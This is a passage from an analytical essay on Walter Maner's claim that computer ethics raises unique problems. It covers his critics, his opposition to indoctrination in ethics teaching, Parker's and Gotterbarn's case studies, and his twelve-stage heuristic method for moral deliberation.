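The philosopher Herman Tavani objects to an earlier step. According to course notes from WelTec, a New Zealand institute of technology, he considers it a fallacy to infer unique ethical issues from issues that are unique to the technology. For example, forging banknotes on a colour photocopier was still forgery when the machines were new. Maner comes close to this fallacy in the abstract of *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, where he writes that some issues "inherit the unique properties of the technology". He can answer that he meant the analogy test to prevent it, because applying the test means considering moral intuitions as well as machines. That is a fair defence of the test, but he didn't always apply it that way. He rejected the odometer analogy for a technical reason and the oil distributor analogy for commercial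 ones.

### Does the field need problems of its own?

Maner also wrote that computer ethics must have a "unique domain" if it is to last as a separate field. Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, think his argument from this claim is invalid. Even if a separate field needs a unique domain, finding one doesn't prove that the field should exist. Maner could say instead that a unique domain is sufficient for a separate field, which would make the argument valid but less plausible. They add that a discipline doesn't become unique just because its topic is. Environmental ethics, for example, is not the only field concerned with the value of life, but it may differ from the others in its methods or aims.

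Floridi and Sanders sort the debate into five positions. Some people think that computer ethics has no foundation, and Gotterbarn treats it as a professional ethics for people who work in computing. Maner takes the radical position that it needs a completely new approach, while Johnson takes the conservative position that existing theories are enough. Floridi and Sanders also criticise Johnson, because she doesn't say which theory to use, and because a new species of moral problem could be so unlike earlier ones that it needs a new approach. The fifth position is their own, information ethics. It is in one way more radical than anything in Maner's paper, since it gives everything that exists, living or not, at least a minimal moral claim.

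The label "radical" fits Maner's closing remarks better than the rest of his paper. As Floridi and Sanders say, all of his examples can be disputed. But he had accepted that problems transformed by computers were enough to justify computer ethics as a field, so he could have dropped the claim that it has a unique domain without weakening his case much.

Himma had written an earlier paper called *The relationship between the uniqueness of computer ethics and its independence* (2003). The example of medical ethics suggests that a field can be independent without being unique. Honesty and consent matter outside hospitals too, but a philosopher needs to know a fair amount about medicine to say anything useful about how they apply in hospitals. Floridi and Sanders likewise think that computer ethics deserves independent study partly because it requires specialised knowledge.

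Maner ends the 1996 paper with a puzzle that he credits to Gotterbarn. The printing press, the locomotive, the telephone and the tractor all changed society, but there is no printing-press ethics or tractor ethics, so why should there be computer ethics? Maner doesn't answer the question, and he left it out of the 1999 version.

Moor's idea of logical malleability provides much of an answer. A tractor does a limited number of jobs, mostly on farms, but people keep finding new uses for computers in every part of life. As a result, they keep running into policy vacuums. This explains why computers raise so many problems, but not why any of them would be new in kind.

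The puzzle's premise is also slightly doubtful. *The History of Digital Ethics* describes significant ethical and legal discussion that followed printing and mass communication, including press and libel laws, and says that media ethics became a standard academic field after the Second World War. So something close to printing-press ethics exists, but it is named after what people do with the machine. Stahl thinks computer ethics and AI ethics have both focused too much on one kind of artefact, and would rather study the wider systems of people and technology in which the problems arise.

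Stahl also finds that the topics of computer ethics have stayed largely the same, and that many continue in the debate about AI. This is roughly what Johnson would expect. *The History of Digital Ethics* is closer to Maner's view, since it separates old issues that digital technology has changed, such as surveillance, from issues that "did not exist at all" before, such as automated weapons and search engines. Johnson would presumably say a weapon that chooses its own targets still raises the old questions of who may be killed and who is to blame.

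## How Maner thought ethics should be taught and decided

Maner wanted computer ethics courses to teach students how to reason about moral questions, and he began his 1996 paper by objecting to courses that trained them to hold approved opinions. A 1991 curriculum report had suggested that American computer science degrees give social issues 11 of the 271 hours of foundation material. Accreditation boards also required some ethics, and Maner suspected this was partly because they believed future programmers needed "remedial moral education". He had used the boards' requirement to advertise the second Starter Kit, but he didn't like this reason for it.

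### Good judgment and good judgments

Bynum had written that he hoped the subject would develop "good judgment" in students. Maner approved, because he took Bynum to mean the process of reasoning from principles to a decision. But he thought teachers could easily slip into wanting students to make good judgments, in the plural, that is, to agree with the profession about particular cases. A teacher who does this has moved from the process of moral deliberation to its products, perhaps without noticing.

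Suppose one student writes that copying a program for a friend is wrong, giving as the only reason that the lecturer said so, and another argues carefully that it is harmless. A teacher who cares about how students reach their conclusions will give the second student the better mark, even if the lecturer was right.

Maner compares training in professional norms to a university course on sexual relationships that aims to socialise students into "high standards" of sexual conduct, and in which anyone who falls short is contradicted or discredited. He says most people would see that such a course was more political than academic. He finds indoctrination repugnant even when the norms are reasonable, as he thinks professional norms often are.

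The comparison is a little unfair, because a careless programmer can hurt strangers, whereas sexual conduct between consenting adults is largely their own business. Medical schools train students to keep patients' secrets, and few people call that political. Maner could reply that a medical school can insist on the behaviour and still let students argue that the rule is wrong. That's a good reply, but he would be accepting some training in norms.

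### Parker's 47 cases

According to Maner, the suspicion that computer professionals were morally unprepared rested on mostly anecdotal research. Perhaps the earliest was a study that Donn Parker ran in 1977 at SRI International, a research institute in California. Parker wrote 47 hypothetical cases, each about a page long, and invited highly trained people from various fields to classify each thing a character did or failed to do as unethical, not unethical, or raising no ethics issue. The participants still disagreed a good deal after discussing each case exhaustively.

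In one case, a police file clerk with access to local and federal databases regularly gives a company representative the arrest records of new employees as a favour. Nine of the 33 people who judged this case thought the disclosure raised no ethics issue.

The study doesn't show that computer professionals lacked moral sensitivity, though casual readers could conclude that it does. Most of the participants worked in computing, but Parker didn't identify the professions of the nine who saw no issue. If 17 of the 33 participants worked in computing, all nine could have been among the other 16. Even if all nine were programmers, Parker would have needed a similar group of, say, accountants to show that programmers were any worse.

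The nine may also have had better reasons than Maner's summary suggests. Keith Miller retells what appears to be the same case in the teaching volume edited by Bynum and colleagues. In his version, a programmer in charge of the police database gives the records to a friend in a company's personnel department. The job applicants have signed forms letting the company investigate their backgrounds, police arrest blotters are already public, and courts, lawyers and banks regularly get the same service. Miller adapted the case from Parker's book, and it is unclear whether he added any of these facts.

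Someone who knew all this could reasonably think the disclosure was acceptable. It's harder to see how it raised no ethical issue, since the programmer did it privately for a friend, and people can lose a job over an arrest even if they are never convicted. So the study is decent evidence that trained people can miss a moral question or disagree about whether there is one.

Parker later published a follow-up study with Susan Swope and Bruce Baker. Maner says in a footnote that it corrected some of the problems with the original method, but he does not say what those problems were or what the new study found.

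### Professional behaviour and horror stories

Maner ranks two practical justifications for computer ethics as the weakest of his six. One is that studying the subject will make people behave like responsible professionals. He says this is at worst a disguised call for indoctrination, and at best depends on an "elusive connection" between knowing what is right and doing it. He compares it to studying religion to become more spiritual, which may work for some people but not reliably.

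These two complaints don't fit together very well, because indoctrination is mainly a worry if the training works. Maner also cites no evidence about whether ethics courses change anyone's behaviour. A course that made a few programmers more careful might be worth teaching even if it had no effect on the rest.

The other justification is that the subject will teach people to avoid computer abuse and catastrophes. Maner agrees that everyone should try to prevent them, but has several objections to building a course on horror stories:

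- They are mostly about bad conduct, so students learn what to avoid but not what to imitate.
- They may prevent students from forming a healthy view of their profession, as Leon Tabak had argued.
- They are rare and extreme, and so seem remote from daily work.
- People who abuse computers are probably "morally bankrupt", and others can learn little from them.
- Many catastrophes are unintended, so they offer little guidance to someone deciding what to do.
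- A list of disasters doesn't add up to a coherent idea of the subject.

The objection about unintended catastrophes is the least convincing. One of Miller's cases is the Therac-25, a radiation machine with a programming error that could leave its beam at high power when a technician switched modes. A patient died after a treatment in March 1986. Technicians and doctors examined the machine and concluded it was safe, and a second patient received a fatal dose that April. Nobody intended either death, but an engineer can learn a lot from the decision to keep using the machine. Maner himself relies in the 1996 paper on unintended failures, including the hospital breakdown and the lost Venus probe.

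Maner seems to have reconsidered one objection. The 1999 version, *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, omits the remark about morally bankrupt people and keeps the other five objections.

### Gotterbarn's professional ethics

Maner argued mainly against Donald Gotterbarn, who taught computer science students at East Tennessee State University. Gotterbarn thought computer ethics should be about the decisions that working computer professionals face. He pointed out that professions such as medicine and engineering publish their moral responsibilities in a code of ethics and require people to study professional ethics before they join. He wanted computing to do the same.

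In an essay in the teaching volume, Maner describes a "capstone" course for students near the end of their degrees. He doesn't think the teacher has to be a philosopher, because people can largely ignore the complexities of moral theory when they discuss concrete cases. He also thinks that too much theory encourages students to believe that "ethics is a matter of opinion". Professional standards help them see that some opinions deserve more weight than others.

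Maner quotes one phrase from this essay, about the "socialization" of students into "professional norms", and calls it one of Gotterbarn's six goals for computer ethics, but the six goals were for the capstone course. Gotterbarn also wanted students in the course to be able to anticipate ethical issues, reason from professional standards to practical applications, and solve ethical problems.

Gotterbarn's course doesn't look much like indoctrination. His students played employees of a consulting company with a $600,000 contract for a communications system. He privately asked each team leader to add something to the program without telling anyone. One request was to display IBM's share price four dollars too low for an hour every Thursday. Another was to add ten cents a share to customers' recorded costs and pocket the money later. This is close to Maner's example of salami slicing.

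One student refused and told others about the request. When she handed in her team's work, Gotterbarn fired her in front of the class and sent her out of the room, as they had secretly arranged. The class then discussed what employees owe to employers and clients, and when they should report wrongdoing. The leaders who had done as he asked were "not pleased" to have their guilt pointed out. Students could learn a good deal from this exercise about moral reasoning and how easily people go along with an employer.

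Maner and Gotterbarn would disagree about a student who reasons well and concludes that one of the profession's standards is wrong. Maner would count this as a success. The student would have fallen short of Gotterbarn's goal of socialisation, and his list doesn't include learning to criticise the standards. They also disagree about how much philosophy students need. Gotterbarn's approach is probably better preparation for the ordinary pressures of a first job, while Maner's is better for cases that the standards don't cover or where they are mistaken.

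C. Dianne Martin and Hilary Holz had raised this objection before Maner, criticising Gotterbarn in the same teaching volume. They thought he assumed that computing students couldn't cope with philosophy and that teachers already had the right answers to give them. Their first-year students at George Washington University had coped well with moral theory, and often enjoyed it. Martin and Holz wanted to teach a framework for making decisions, which is close to what Maner later worked on.

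The 1999 version leaves out Parker's study, the sexual conduct comparison and the criticism of Gotterbarn. Maner may have softened towards Gotterbarn, or he may only have needed the space. He kept the phrase "a disguised call for moral indoctrination", so he evidently hadn't changed his mind about the main point.

### Twelve stages

In *Heuristic Methods for Computer Ethics*, Maner (2002) turned to what he called procedural ethics, the methods of reflection and deliberation that make moral judgment as reliable as possible. He thought no general algorithm could guarantee sound moral deliberation in the way that long division guarantees the right answer if people follow it correctly. He was interested in heuristics, which guide a decision without guaranteeing the result. For example, a chess player who checks every possible capture before moving will blunder less often but can still lose.

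Maner examined procedures commonly recommended in applied ethics and mapped them onto a uniform set of twelve stages. He identified common faults, then showed how to adapt the resulting model for general use and for computer ethics. The paper's abstract doesn't name the stages or the faults.

Two other procedures give an idea of what such a comparison involves, though it is unclear whether Maner considered either of them. Martin and Holz taught their students five questions from the medical ethicist Robert Veatch. Applied to Miller's version of the arrest-records case, they might go like this:

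1. *What makes right acts right?* The students might say good consequences, respect for people's rights, or some of each.
2. *To whom is moral duty owed?* The programmer owes something to the applicants and the police department as well as to his friend.
3. *What kinds of acts are right?* Keeping confidences is one kind, and using official access only for official purposes is another.
4. *How do the rules apply here?* The applicants agreed to an investigation by the company, but not obviously to a private favour from someone with access to national records.
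5. *What ought to be done?* The programmer should probably refuse, and tell his friend to make an official request.

Students in a computer science course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) follow a longer procedure. They consider each policy's consequences for each affected group, identify the applicable laws, and weigh conflicting principles. They then compare the results with the law and with professional codes before concluding. In the arrest-records case, they would have to find out whether the law allowed the disclosure, which Veatch's questions don't expressly cover. Students using Veatch's questions would have to say what makes an act right in the first place. Comparing the two procedures makes it easier to see what each leaves out, which is presumably why Maner wanted a uniform set of stages.

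Maner's claim that heuristics make moral deliberation "significantly more robust and dependable" is partly about what happens when people use them. The abstract describes a comparison of procedures but no trial. Researchers could test the claim by giving Parker's cases to two groups, only one of which had the twelve stages, and comparing how many issues each group overlooked.

Such a trial would need a way to tell good judgments from bad ones, which is a problem for Maner's contrast between process and products. If all 33 of Parker's participants had followed a procedure and seen no ethical issue in the arrest-records case, a sensible teacher would suspect the procedure. Maner can still say that teachers shouldn't mark students on their conclusions, but he can't show that a method is reliable without assuming that some conclusions are correct.

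### Reflective equilibrium

In *Computer Ethics and Moral Methodology* (1997), the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven had already proposed a different method, wide reflective equilibrium. SMU's *Two Methods for Applying Ethics* explains that people using reflective equilibrium start from various moral beliefs and intuitions about a case and try to reconcile them or move beyond the conflict between them. They may revise a principle because it gives an unacceptable answer, or give up an intuition because they can't find a good principle to support it. The "wide" version also draws on background theories, such as a theory of what privacy is for.

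Someone might begin the arrest-records case with the principle that anyone may pass on public information, but also feel that the programmer did something wrong. They could resolve the conflict by changing the principle so that people with special access to records may use that access only in ways the department has approved. This would explain why regular disclosures to banks seem different from a favour to a friend. But a student may still wonder why banks should see the records, and then the approved disclosures need a justification too.

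Van den Hoven thinks this describes practical moral reasoning without the "false pretenses of quasi-algorithmic procedures" and preserves the ideal that people should justify their decisions to one another in public. He wrote five years before Maner's paper, so he wasn't criticising it, and Maner expressly denied that he had an algorithm. Still, a list of twelve stages can easily look like an algorithm, and a student may think that completing the stages proves the answer.

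The two methods are compatible, since people could try to reach reflective equilibrium at one stage of a longer procedure. Reflective equilibrium better explains why a judgment is justified, but a list of stages is probably easier to teach and more likely to remind a busy programmer to think about the job applicants.

### Later use

There is little sign that people took up Maner's model. PhilArchive lists only two works that cite *Heuristic methods for computer ethics*, though such lists are often incomplete. One is a 2010 article by John Sullins about robots in war, and its abstract doesn't mention Maner's stages.

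The other is by Gotterbarn, who was working on decision procedures himself by 2007. He argued that such procedures don't clearly separate the effects of the different features of a situation, so people who use them may remove good features along with bad ones or miss workable alternatives. For example, a police department that reacted to the arrest-records case by banning all disclosures to employers would also stop checks that applicants had agreed to. Gotterbarn proposed a modified form of line drawing, which compares a disputed case with clearly acceptable and clearly wrong ones.

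*A Survey of Ethical Reasoning Methods* (España, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2023) searched five academic databases and Google for methods suited to information technology and selected ten, which did not include Maner's. Practitioners or researchers had tried most of the ten in real projects, workshops or classes. The survey took only the first 100 results from each search, so it could have missed a paper from 2002, but it would probably have found a widely used method.
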